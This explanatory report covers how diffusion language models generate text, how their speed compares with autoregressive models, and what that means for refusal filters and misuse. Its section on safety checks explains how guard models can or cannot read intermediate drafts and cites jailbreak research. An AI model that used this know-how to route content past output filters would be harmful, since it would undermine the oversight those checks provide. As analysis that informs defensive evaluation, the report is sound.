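# Safety risks of diffusion language models: fast generation, misuse and filtering

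## How diffusion language models write text

A diffusion language model starts from a block of masked or random tokens (words or pieces of words) and refines all the positions in parallel until they form readable text. Most chatbots today use an older design, the autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, each depending only on those before it. Researchers adapted diffusion from image generation, and since 2025 universities and companies have released diffusion language models that hold conversations, write code and solve mathematics problems at a useful level.

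The main selling point of diffusion language models is speed. A model that settles many tokens per round can finish an answer several times sooner than one that produces them one at a time. Such models raise two worries for anyone who deploys or releases them. Faster generation may make misuse easier, and developers designed most refusal training and filters for text that grows from left to right. How serious these worries are depends a good deal on what information the model uses for each prediction and when a token becomes final.

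### One token at a time

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a text by splitting it into a chain of next-token predictions. For a text x of n tokens, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula, which written out in full is

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so the third factor is the probability of the third token given the first two. The formula is exact, since any distribution over sequences factors this way, and it also gives a way to generate text. The network runs over the prompt and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler, the program that turns those probabilities into text, draws one token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass and is the main unit for measuring computation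 in generation. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, and each must finish before the next can start.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) highlights two other consequences of autoregressive generation. First, the model never revisits a token, so an early mistake stays in the text and influences what follows. The model can write "correction" and try again, but it cannot delete the first attempt. Second, it picks each token from the preceding context alone.

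### Corrupting text and learning to restore it

Diffusion has a forward process, which gradually corrupts a clean example until only noise remains, and a reverse process, in which a neural network learns to undo the corruption. To generate something new, the sampler starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly. For images, adding noise means making small random changes to the pixels. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because there are no intermediate steps between "cat" and "dog". Text models therefore need another kind of noise, and the large open models replace words with either blanks or random words.

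Masked diffusion uses blanks. For each training text, LLaDA, the model that Nie and colleagues built, picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a placeholder with probability t, and learns to predict what is missing. Training drives down the loss

loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | partly masked text), summed over the masked positions i

averaged over texts and masking rates. Only the blanks count towards the sum, and the factor 1/t makes up for there being few of them when t is small. The exercise resembles the fill-in-the-blank training of BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text. BERT kept its masking rate fixed, though, while LLaDA's covers the whole range, so the network practises on everything from a single missing word to an empty page. Those are the conditions it meets during generation. The loss also has a mathematical guarantee: it is an upper bound on the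 negative log-probability of the text, so a lower loss puts a higher floor under the probability that the model gives to real writing.

Diffusion language models generate text in denoising steps. At each step, the model predicts every position in the block and the sampler keeps some of the predictions. LLaDA begins with an answer made entirely of blanks. A step that moves from masking rate t to a lower rate s fills in all the blanks at once, then re-blanks a fraction s/t of the new predictions. For an eight-token answer generated in four equal steps, the first step goes from 1 to 0.75, so the sampler fills eight blanks, re-blanks six and keeps two. The second goes from 0.75 to 0.5, so the sampler fills the six remaining blanks, re-blanks four and keeps two more. After the fourth step, no blanks remain. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to re-blank, but Nie and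 colleagues also describe a version that re-blanks those with the lowest confidence.

Blanking a predicted token again so that a later denoising step can replace it is called remasking. LLaDA's basic sampler remasks only tokens predicted in the current step, so any token that survives that step is permanent. This is because the forward process only adds blanks, so training never includes wrong visible tokens for the network to replace. Newer samplers also remask tokens kept in earlier steps, which improves the text considerably. Kuleshov and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04, while diffusion with remasking scored 0.40 at 1,024 steps and 0.66 at 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

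Uniform diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the main large example. During training, each token in a block has probability t of being replaced by one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and the network learns to predict the original at every position. Because the replaced tokens aren't marked, the network has to allow for any token being wrong, even a plausible one, and so it learns to revise text. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models typically train faster and predict text better, while uniform models are better suited to fast sampling because they can correct the errors it introduces.

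| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The prompt | A block of blanks | A block of random tokens |
| What can still change | Nothing already written | Blanks, plus kept tokens if the sampler remasks them | Every position in the current block |
| When a token becomes final | At once | When the sampler keeps it, unless it allows later remasking | When the whole block is finished |
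| Examples | Gemma 4, Qwen2.5 | LLaDA, Dream | DiffusionGemma |

Both kinds of diffusion model usually work block by block. A block is a stretch of text that the model refines together, and longer answers consist of several blocks written from left to right.

### Attention in both directions

Attention lets a network use the tokens at other positions when it predicts the token at one position. Autoregressive models block attention to later tokens. LLaDA does not have this restriction, and DiffusionGemma removes it within the block it is generating. The prediction for earlier words can therefore depend on the current draft of later words.

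Google DeepMind illustrates the effect with a prompt that asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google made DiffusionGemma, answered −1, worked through the calculation and then had to append a correction to −25. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but the model changed this to −15 in the next step and to −25 in a later one, as the reasoning further along the block took shape. The finished text took five steps and did not include the earlier wrong answers.

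The mechanism does not always work. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found cases where an early answer became fixed in the draft before the reasoning had settled. This happened often when changing the answer would have changed its length and so shifted every later token.

Even with attention in both directions, a diffusion model can produce tokens in the same step that don't fit together. Each prediction can draw on the whole block as it stood at the start of the step, but the sampler then draws each new token independently of the others. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as the typical result. Suppose the model considers "she sells" and "they sell" equally likely. "She" and "they" then each have probability one half at the first position, as do "sells" and "sell" at the second. Independent draws produce each of the four combinations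 with probability one quarter, so the output is ungrammatical half the time ("she sell" or "they sells"), even though the model's predictions for each position were fine.

An autoregressive model avoids this clash because it draws "she" first and conditions the verb on it. A diffusion model could do the same by keeping one token per step, but it would lose its speed. Practical samplers compromise by keeping several tokens at once only where the predictions make a clash unlikely.

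### DiffusionGemma's sampler, step by step

DiffusionGemma measures that room by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if a single token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens split it evenly. With Google DeepMind's recommended default settings, generation works as follows.

1. The network processes the prompt once, with ordinary left-to-right attention, and stores the result in a cache for later passes to consult.
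2. The sampler fills a block of 256 positions with tokens drawn uniformly at random. Google DeepMind call this block the canvas.
3. One forward pass gives a probability distribution for every position. The sampler sharpens these distributions by a setting called temperature, which falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the schedule, so that later steps favour the leading candidates more strongly.
4. From the second step on, the sampler checks whether it can stop. It does so if the top prediction at every position is the same as in the previous step and the average entropy is no higher than 0.005.
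5. Otherwise it draws a candidate token for each position, ranks the positions from most to least certain, and keeps candidates from the top of the ranking until their combined entropy has used up a budget of 0.1.
6. It replaces all the other positions with new random tokens and returns to the third stage. The limit is 48 denoising steps; the average is about 12.
7. When the block is finished, the sampler freezes it, adds it to the cache and starts on the next block of random tokens, until the model produces a marker that ends its turn.

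The entropy budget determines how many tokens the sampler keeps at each step. The sampler keeps a position if the entropies of all the more certain positions add up to 0.1 or less, so it always keeps at least one token. If the model gives each leading candidate 99 per cent and the remainder to one alternative, each position has an entropy of about 0.056 and the sampler keeps two. At 99.9 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.008 and the sampler keeps thirteen, so a small gain in certainty can greatly increase the number of tokens kept per step. In the "she sells" example, both positions have an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler would keep only one and could choose the other to fit it at the next step.

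When the sampler re-randomises a position, the model retains some of what it had computed about that position. This is because of self-conditioning, in which each step passes the next a vector for every position along with the tokens. The vector is an average of the vocabulary's internal representations, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The finished block consists of the top prediction at every position, even where the sampler had not kept a token in the previous step.

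Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded how this procedure behaved over 600 generations. On mathematics, code and open-ended questions, the sampler first accepted about 13 to 26 tokens of content per step. The order leaned towards left-to-right, scoring between 0.43 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect reading order and 0 means no relation to it. Output in JSON, a rigid data format, scored about zero. The sampler also routinely revised its output, dropping tokens it had already accepted 7.5 times per generation on average, and at least once in 380 of the 600 runs.

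The number of steps varies with the task. In thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, Google DeepMind report about 9 steps per block on grade-school mathematics and 17 on competitive programming. The model needed a second stage of training to reach such low counts. The first stage taught it to denoise, but it often fell into loops of repeated words when limited to 48 steps. The second trained it to get good results from few steps. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can change the step limit, the temperature or the whole sampler, so a refusal rate measured at the default settings describes the model only at those settings.

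### A six-token example

Suppose a user asks how many legs a spider has, and the block has only six positions. This example follows DiffusionGemma's rules but uses invented probabilities.

| Forward pass | Left to right: text so far | Diffusion: block going in | Diffusion: top predictions | Diffusion: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | lamp Oslo of seven green run | A spiders have eight legs . | Keeps "eight", "legs" and the full stop |
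| 2 | A spider | tin may blue eight legs . | A spider has eight legs . | Keeps all six |
| 3 | A spider has | A spider has eight legs . | A spider has eight legs . | Stops |
| 4 | A spider has eight | | | |
| 5 | A spider has eight legs | | | |
| 6 | A spider has eight legs . | | | |

In the first pass, the block contains only noise, so the model bases its predictions on the question. The answer almost certainly contains "eight legs" and ends with a full stop. Suppose the positions for "eight", "legs" and the full stop have entropies of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Their sum, 0.12, uses up the entropy budget, so the sampler keeps only these three tokens. The first three words could still be "A spider has" or something like "Most spiders have", and the top predictions mix the two into "A spiders have". The sampler replaces those three words with new random tokens.

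In the second pass, the kept words narrow the choices for the remaining words, and the opening becomes consistent. The sampler cannot stop yet because two of its top predictions have changed since the first pass. The third pass changes nothing and the entropy is close to zero, so the block is finished after three forward passes, compared with six for the left-to-right model.

A masked model would have started from six blanks and, in its basic form, could not have changed "eight" after the first pass. DiffusionGemma could still have replaced it in the second or third. The diffusion version also produces the number, which is the substance of the answer, in the first pass, before the sentence has a subject. The left-to-right version produces it in the fourth pass, after the words that lead up to it.

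### The main models

Researchers first tried diffusion on text in 2021. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) writes that those early systems corrupted the tokens themselves. In 2022, he says, several groups turned words into continuous vectors so that they could add the kind of noise used for images, but after 2023 nearly all new work went back to corrupting tokens. He speculates that this was partly because a continuous model had been measured in 2023 as 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. Researchers have since begun to return to the continuous approach. In 2024, models that corrupt tokens started to match autoregressive models in quality at small scale, and larger versions soon followed.

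Renmin University of China and Ant Group released LLaDA in February 2025. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They found it competitive overall with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. In April 2025, *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) described a model that needed less new training because it started from the weights, or parameter values, of Qwen2.5, an existing autoregressive model. Its developers converted Qwen2.5 to masked diffusion with 580 billion tokens of further training. Both teams published open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. LLaDA became the default subject for academic work on diffusion models. Its first chat version was trained only on example conversations, without the reinforcement learning that commercial developers commonly add, and results on how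 readily it refuses requests should be interpreted with that in mind.

Meanwhile, companies kept their models on their own servers. Inception, a start-up, sold access to Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, and followed it with Mercury 2 in February 2026. Google opened a demonstration of its model through a waiting list on 20 May 2025 (Google, *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model*, 2025).

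DiffusionGemma brought the two lines together in June 2026 as a leading laboratory's model with open weights, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Chowdhry, 2026, *Google Introduces DiffusionGemma, Delivering Up To 4x Faster Text Generation*). It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Google made it from Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. The conversion made the model somewhat less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DiffusionGemma scores 73.2 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for Gemma 4.

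The LLaDA line now includes a model with 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a stronger 8-billion-parameter successor to the original. Nvidia has released open models that can switch between diffusion and left-to-right writing. However, Kuleshov and colleagues note that, as of October 2026, nobody had trained a diffusion language model at the scale of the best autoregressive ones.

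### What a safety check can read, and when

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Evaluating a system requires both rates, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

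A guard model that checks the prompt works the same way for autoregressive and diffusion models, because the prompt is complete before generation starts. Checking the output works differently for the two. After 50 forward passes, an autoregressive model has produced 50 final tokens and none of the text that follows them. A check can run on the text so far as it grows and stop the answer at any token.

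With a diffusion model, a check that runs after a single forward pass can read a prediction for all 256 positions. Early predictions can indicate the answer's length and topic. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step it predicted, with near certainty, that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the finished answer ran to 50 tokens. Across 800 prompts from real users, they compared every candidate token with a probability above 0.03 with the finished text. From the first steps onwards, more than 85 per cent of the candidates matched or resembled a final token at most ten positions away. Because this criterion is generous, the result is better evidence that early drafts are on topic than that they are accurate.

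Drafts also change between steps. When Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer given first, the draft contained 9 at the fourth step and 8 three steps later. In another test, they asked for a number sequence with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text didn't include a token that the answer depended on. A check that acts on drafts may therefore block text that would have ended up harmless, and a harmless draft doesn't guarantee that the final text will be harmless too.

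The check learns more from the model's list of top predictions than from the tokens passed between steps. Those tokens are mostly noise early on, because they include a fresh random one at every position the sampler did not keep. The model also passes along vectors that nobody can read directly. Engels and colleagues tested whether these vectors hide anything important by reducing them to the candidates with a probability of at least 0.03, and DiffusionGemma's benchmark scores stayed about the same. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up, reports good performance with only the top candidate at each position, with rare exceptions. For this model, the readable draft seems to contain nearly everything that matters, but Engels and colleagues warn that models with other designs or training could be more opaque.

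Diffusion language models finish text in larger pieces than autoregressive models do. When an autoregressive model writes a 1,000-token answer, a check can run on the text after each token. DiffusionGemma produces an answer of the same length in four blocks, with around a dozen drafts of each. Between blocks it works much like an autoregressive model, since each new block depends on the finished ones, which can't be revised. A check that requires final wording can't start until the first block is finished, and that block can hold up to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An earlier check has to use the drafts, which exist only inside the program that runs the model, so a filter that receives text through an ordinary web interface doesn't receive them.

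## Measuring how much faster they are

Google DeepMind reported that DiffusionGemma writes about seven times as fast as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from, when one person has a chip to themselves. It also reported that on a server with more than about 32 simultaneous users, the same chip produces more text with Gemma 4. Which result matters for risk depends on who is using the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own graphics card gets the faster writing from DiffusionGemma. Someone who wants as much text as possible from rented chips can run many requests at once, and would then get more from Gemma 4. Anyone who argues that speed amplifies harm, as researchers did in 2025, therefore has to specify whether they mean the speed for one user or the total output of a chip.

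### Three measures of speed

Tokens per forward pass is the number of finished tokens divided by the number of times the network runs. It is 1 for a plain autoregressive model. For DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind counted every denoising step plus one extra pass between blocks to cache the finished block. A 1,024-token answer has four blocks, so at 12 steps per block it takes 48 denoising passes and 3 caching passes, or about 20 tokens per pass. This measure doesn't account for how long each pass takes.

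Tokens per second for one user includes that time:

tokens per second = tokens per forward pass ÷ seconds per forward pass

The speed of a single request, in tokens per second, determines how long a person waits for an answer. Total server throughput is the combined tokens per second of all requests that a chip processes together. It determines what the text costs, because the chip costs the same per hour however many requests share it.

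The last two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an ordinary autoregressive model, on one chip. A single user received 176 tokens per second. With 64 users, each received 57 tokens per second, but the total across all users rose to 3,662.

### Why writing one token at a time leaves a chip idle

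In every forward pass, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and calculates with them. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) compared the amount of calculation with the amount of reading using arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte read. Each chip has a break-even intensity, equal to its peak calculation rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that value, memory bandwidth limits the speed. The Nvidia A6000 in their analysis can do 154.8 trillion calculations per second and breaks even at 201.6 calculations per byte, which implies that it can read about 768 billion bytes per second.

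On that chip, one pass through a model with 8 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, reads 16 billion bytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. Producing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and these 16 billion calculations take about 0.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time in this simplified case. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) gives a more cautious general figure of less than 20 per cent of a chip's peak throughput for autoregressive models at small batch sizes.

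A busy server can fill the chip's idle time with other people's requests, reading each weight once and applying it to one token from each conversation. A diffusion model fills that time with more positions of the same answer, which works even for a single user. *DiffusionGemma*, Google's launch announcement (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), compares an autoregressive model on a personal machine to a typewriter, with the chip mostly waiting for the next keystroke.

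A DiffusionGemma step processes 256 positions but takes only 3.2 times as much chip time as a one-token step of Gemma 4. Part of the increase comes from the design that both models share, in which each layer contains 128 small sub-networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. A block of 256 tokens needs about 84 different experts, so the chip has more weights to read. Turning predictions into tokens also takes longer, at 3.06 milliseconds for DiffusionGemma compared with 0.56 for Gemma 4.

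The speed-up for one user is the number of tokens per pass divided by the slowdown of each pass. Both models also spend about a millisecond per pass on overhead, which reduces the slowdown from 3.2 to about 2.8. DiffusionGemma averages 19.74 tokens per pass, so the speed-up is 19.74 ÷ 2.8, or about 7.

### DiffusionGemma's lead for a single user

Google DeepMind averaged speeds over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, at batch size 1 and excluding prompt-processing time. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia's previous generation, and FP8 means the model stores its numbers in 8 bits. Multi-token prediction is an add-on to Gemma 4 that drafts the next few tokens for the main model to check.

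| Model | Hardware and precision | Tokens per forward pass | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | One H100, FP8 | 19.74 | 1,479 |
| Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction | One H100, FP8 | 1.40 | 303 |
| Gemma 4 | One H100, FP8 | 1.00 | 204 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Eight B200s, 16-bit | 4.63 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | One H100, 16-bit | 1.79 | 49 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | Not known (public web service) | Not known | About 600 |

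Only the Gemma rows make a fair comparison, because they used the same chip and precision and nearly the same network. LLaDA 2.1 Flash has 100 billion parameters and ran on eight newer chips. Nemotron ran with 16-bit numbers, which double the data to read compared with FP8. Google DeepMind estimated that FP8 would speed such a model up by at most a factor of two, and more typically 1.5, so Nemotron would still be far behind. For Mercury 2, Google DeepMind had to infer the speed from response times, by fitting each request's total time to its prompt length, output length and a fixed delay.

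DiffusionGemma's speed also varied widely by task, from 732 tokens per second on instruction-following tests to 1,981 on short Python functions, both without thinking mode. Its answers are also shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens in thinking mode, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4. Based on these averages, a complete answer takes about 3 seconds with DiffusionGemma and about 24 seconds with Gemma 4 using multi-token prediction.

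Few people own an H100, so the speed on a gaming card is probably the better figure for someone running a downloaded copy at home. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag report more than 700 tokens per second on the high-end RTX 5090, and say that a compressed version of the model fits in 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. They warn that Apple's computers may not get the same speedup, because their chips have less computing power relative to their memory bandwidth and so less idle capacity to use.

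### What the speed costs in quality

DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same weights, at Gemma 4's ordinary speed of 204 tokens per second. Google DeepMind's scores for both modes, measured with thinking on, help show where the loss in quality comes from.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
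| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (harder programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service with software tools) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

Faster generation barely lowers scores on easy tasks. On AIME the model scores 19 points lower, but it regains 15 of them when it writes from left to right, so most of that loss comes from the way it produces text and not from the retraining. On LiveCodeBench and Tau2 Telecom, most of the loss comes from the retraining. A user therefore gets the full benefit of the speed on simple text. On hard problems, repeated attempts use up some of the time saved, or the user can switch the same downloaded model to its slower mode.

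Not all diffusion models have this loss of quality. Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on AIME and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, both higher than Gemma 4's scores. But nobody outside Inception can say what an autoregressive model of the same size and training would have scored.

### The reversal on a busy server

DiffusionGemma's speed advantage depends on idle computing capacity, and a busy server has little. At each step the model calculates predictions for 256 positions but finishes only about 20 tokens on average, so each finished token takes about 13 position calculations, compared with one for Gemma 4. This extra work adds little time while the chip is waiting on memory. Once there are enough requests to keep the arithmetic units busy, the extra work takes capacity away from other users.

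Google DeepMind found the crossover at around 32 concurrent requests, on one H100 in FP8 with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. Below that, DiffusionGemma was faster for each user and had higher total throughput, even when Gemma 4 used multi-token prediction. Above it, Gemma 4 had higher total throughput. The number may change, because Google DeepMind hadn't yet tuned its software for larger batches. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag also say DiffusionGemma can cost more to run in busy cloud services.

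Sahoo and colleagues found a similar pattern on one H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, using 16-bit numbers and answers of 8,192 tokens. DiffusionGemma produced 836 tokens per second for a single request and 1,136 in total at the largest batch that fitted in memory. Their own 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model went from 176 to 3,577. The models differ in size and design, so the growth is more informative than the totals. Larger batches multiplied the autoregressive model's output by about 20 and DiffusionGemma's by about 1.4.

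Two studies from October 2025 found diffusion models slower than autoregressive ones in most conditions. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia A800, with answers of 64 to 2,048 tokens. At default settings, the autoregressive Llama 3.1 was fastest at every length. Fast-dLLM v2, a diffusion model that generates text block by block, came second, and LLaDA came last. LLaDA also slowed sharply as answers grew, because it had no cache and recalculated the entire text at every step. Lengthening the prompt from about 40 to 920 tokens cut LLaDA's throughput by about 75 per cent for the shortest answers, while the other two models lost around 10 per cent.

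Peng and colleagues then let Fast-dLLM v2 keep several high-confidence tokens per step. At batch size 1, this made it up to 3.1 times as fast, raising its speed from 46 to 142 tokens per second, and put it ahead of Llama. It lost that lead at batch sizes above 4 with short prompts and above 2 with long ones.

Kim and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a block-by-block version of LLaDA on one A100. With short prompts, Llama's total throughput kept rising up to a batch size of about 16, while LLaDA's levelled off at a batch size of about 8, with much lower throughput. Their LLaDA refined blocks of 32 tokens and finished one token per step on average, so each finished token required calculations for 32 positions. They concluded that reducing the number of steps was the most important improvement.

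Developers have since done that. Google DeepMind's second stage of training raised DiffusionGemma from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. This may be the main reason its crossover comes at about 32 requests instead of two to four, although the studies used different chips and models. Peng and colleagues also noted that diffusion models had no mature equivalent of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, but vLLM now runs DiffusionGemma. The 2025 results are still good evidence about the older models at their default settings, but they no longer support a general claim that open diffusion models are slow.

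### Fast writing without a diffusion model

Autoregressive models can also use the idle capacity. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. The main model keeps every token before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same probability distribution as text the main model would write alone, so quality doesn't drop. Gemma 4's multi-token prediction is one such method.

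The Uno models, which Sahoo and colleagues released in September 2026, have the drafting built into the main model. Each consists of a finished autoregressive model, whose weights are frozen, and a small set of added diffusion weights, about 0.35 billion parameters in the version based on Qwen3-8B. Each round takes two forward passes.

1. The model appends a few random tokens to the text so far. In one pass, the original weights supply the next token and the diffusion weights help to turn the random tokens into a draft of those that follow.
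2. In a second pass, the original weights alone check the draft, with the same acceptance rule as in speculative decoding.

Sahoo and colleagues compared Uno with two speculative methods: EAGLE-3, whose draft model writes one token at a time, and DFlash, which drafts with a small diffusion model. All three accelerated Qwen3-8B on one H200. The table gives total tokens per second, with each method at its best setting for the load.

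| Requests at once | Qwen3-8B alone | With EAGLE-3 | With DFlash | With Uno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 289 | 369 | 445 |
| 8 | 1,144 | 1,399 | 2,153 | 2,397 |
| 32 | 2,796 | 3,745 | 4,407 | 4,873 |
| 64 | 3,662 | 4,944 | 5,351 | 5,733 |

Uno's developers ran this test themselves, but all three methods beat the plain model at every load in the table. For a single user, Uno is slower than DiffusionGemma. The version of Uno that Sahoo and colleagues trained from scratch reached 405 tokens per second, compared with DiffusionGemma's 836 on the same chip. At full load, that version produced 5,255 tokens per second in total, more than four times as many as DiffusionGemma, and it scored higher on nearly every benchmark.

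Uno is also easier to assess for safety. It generates text according to the original model's probabilities, so refusal rates measured on the original should also apply to Uno. It finalizes tokens from left to right, which suits existing filters.

Other approaches are at an earlier stage. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes networks that turn a list of random numbers into a whole sequence in a single call. Because the network receives all the random numbers before it runs, it can use them together to produce tokens that fit with one another. Some of these networks learn from an existing autoregressive or diffusion model, and others learn directly from text.

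Hardware can remove the bottleneck too. Chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, where reading them takes much less time. An ordinary autoregressive model can then write quickly for a single user without any change to its design. A risk assessment that treats speed as unique to diffusion models would miss these systems.

### How a speed figure can mislead

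Many published speeds were measured only at batch size 1. Peng and colleagues criticised this practice in earlier work on diffusion models, along with the use of a single fixed answer length. Batch size 1 may not reflect even one user's workload. As Sahoo and colleagues point out, one request to an AI agent can set off many parallel calls to the model, and someone automating misuse could also run many calls at once. An assessor should therefore ask for results at several batch sizes, including the largest that fits on the chip.

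Differences in hardware and measurement can change the reported speed by a factor of two. Google DeepMind put Mercury 2 at 489 tokens per second on two benchmarks and 600 on seven, both at high reasoning effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis listed a median of about 987 in July 2026 and 769 at the end of August. Inception, the model's developer, reports about 1,000. Some of Google DeepMind's measurements were too high because in a few runs the model got stuck in a loop and produced 50,000 useless tokens very quickly.

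A new model looks faster when it is compared with a weak baseline. Google DeepMind measured Nemotron at 49 tokens per second in the model's pure diffusion mode. Sahoo and colleagues measured it at 290 in a mode that drafts by diffusion and checks from left to right. They used a somewhat faster chip, but the change of mode probably explains most of the difference.

Gemma 4's baseline speed may also be low. With multi-token prediction, it averaged 1.40 tokens per pass, while Google DeepMind gives a range of 3 to 6 for the best speculative decoding. If Gemma 4 got the same 2.5-fold gain that Qwen3-8B got from Uno, it would reach about 510 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma would then be about three times as fast for a single user, rather than five times as fast.

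Finally, a diffusion model can reach almost any speed by taking fewer steps, but with too few its text is unusable. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) measures the error from choosing several tokens in one step by relative entropy, which compares the tokens' true joint probability with the product of their separate probabilities. For a correct phrase in the "she sells" example, these are one half and one quarter, so the relative entropy is log(½ ÷ ¼) = log 2, or about 0.69. It would be zero if the sampler drew one token at a time. The calculation assumes that the network's predictions are perfect, so better training of the same kind can't remove the error when the sampler keeps both tokens at once.

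A failing model can appear faster than a working one. When DiffusionGemma fell into loops before its second stage of training, it assigned very high probability to the repeated tokens, so the sampler's stopping rule ended the block early, which lowered the average number of steps. A speed figure is therefore meaningful only alongside a quality score from the same runs.

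## Working out what speed adds to misuse

The argument that fast generation amplifies misuse dates from July 2025, when Zhang, Xie and colleagues published *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*. They reasoned that once a model's refusals fail, a faster model produces more harmful text per hour, so one successful attempt can lead to harmful text in bulk. They supported this with a speed test on a single Nvidia RTX A4000 workstation graphics card, where diffusion models with 8 billion parameters wrote up to twice as fast as Meta's Llama.

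The test measured only output, so any harm has to be inferred. A model that writes twice as fast produces twice as much text in the same time, and a speed test gives no evidence that harm grows faster than the amount of text. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the extra speed would increase the potential effect on society exponentially.

For a single user, DiffusionGemma is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction, so the claim about speed is stronger for the newest open model than it was in 2025. Whether more text leads to more harm depends on whether slow generation was limiting the misuse.

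### When faster writing speeds up an operation

A spam campaign, a fraud or a break-in involves other work besides writing, such as creating accounts, reaching people and collecting money. If these steps run side by side, the slowest one sets the pace:

pace of the operation = min(writing rate, delivery rate, rate of handling replies)

If a spammer's accounts can post 1,000 messages an hour before platforms remove them, a model that writes 50,000 messages an hour leads to no more posts than one that writes 10,000.

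If each step has to wait for the one before, the times add up. Let f be the share of the total time that goes on writing, and s the factor by which writing gets faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For DiffusionGemma compared with Gemma 4 using multi-token prediction, s is about 4.9. A job that spends 90 per cent of its time on writing would then run 3.5 times as fast, while one that spends 50 per cent would run 1.7 times as fast and one that spends 20 per cent would run 1.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could only double the speed of a job that spends half its time on other things.

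### Bulk text: spam and influence campaigns

Someone who wants a million messages doesn't need any particular one quickly, so they can run many requests at once. The cost of the text then depends on total throughput, and Gemma 4's overtakes DiffusionGemma's at about 32 simultaneous requests.

Generating the text takes little computing time in any case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled about 9 million. At the speeds that Sahoo and colleagues measured on one H200 chip, the autoregressive Qwen3-8B would write that much in about 41 minutes when handling 64 requests at once. DiffusionGemma would take about 2 hours and 11 minutes at its largest batch size. The agency had spent up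 to ten weeks registering the websites' domains, so a faster model would have made almost no difference to its schedule.

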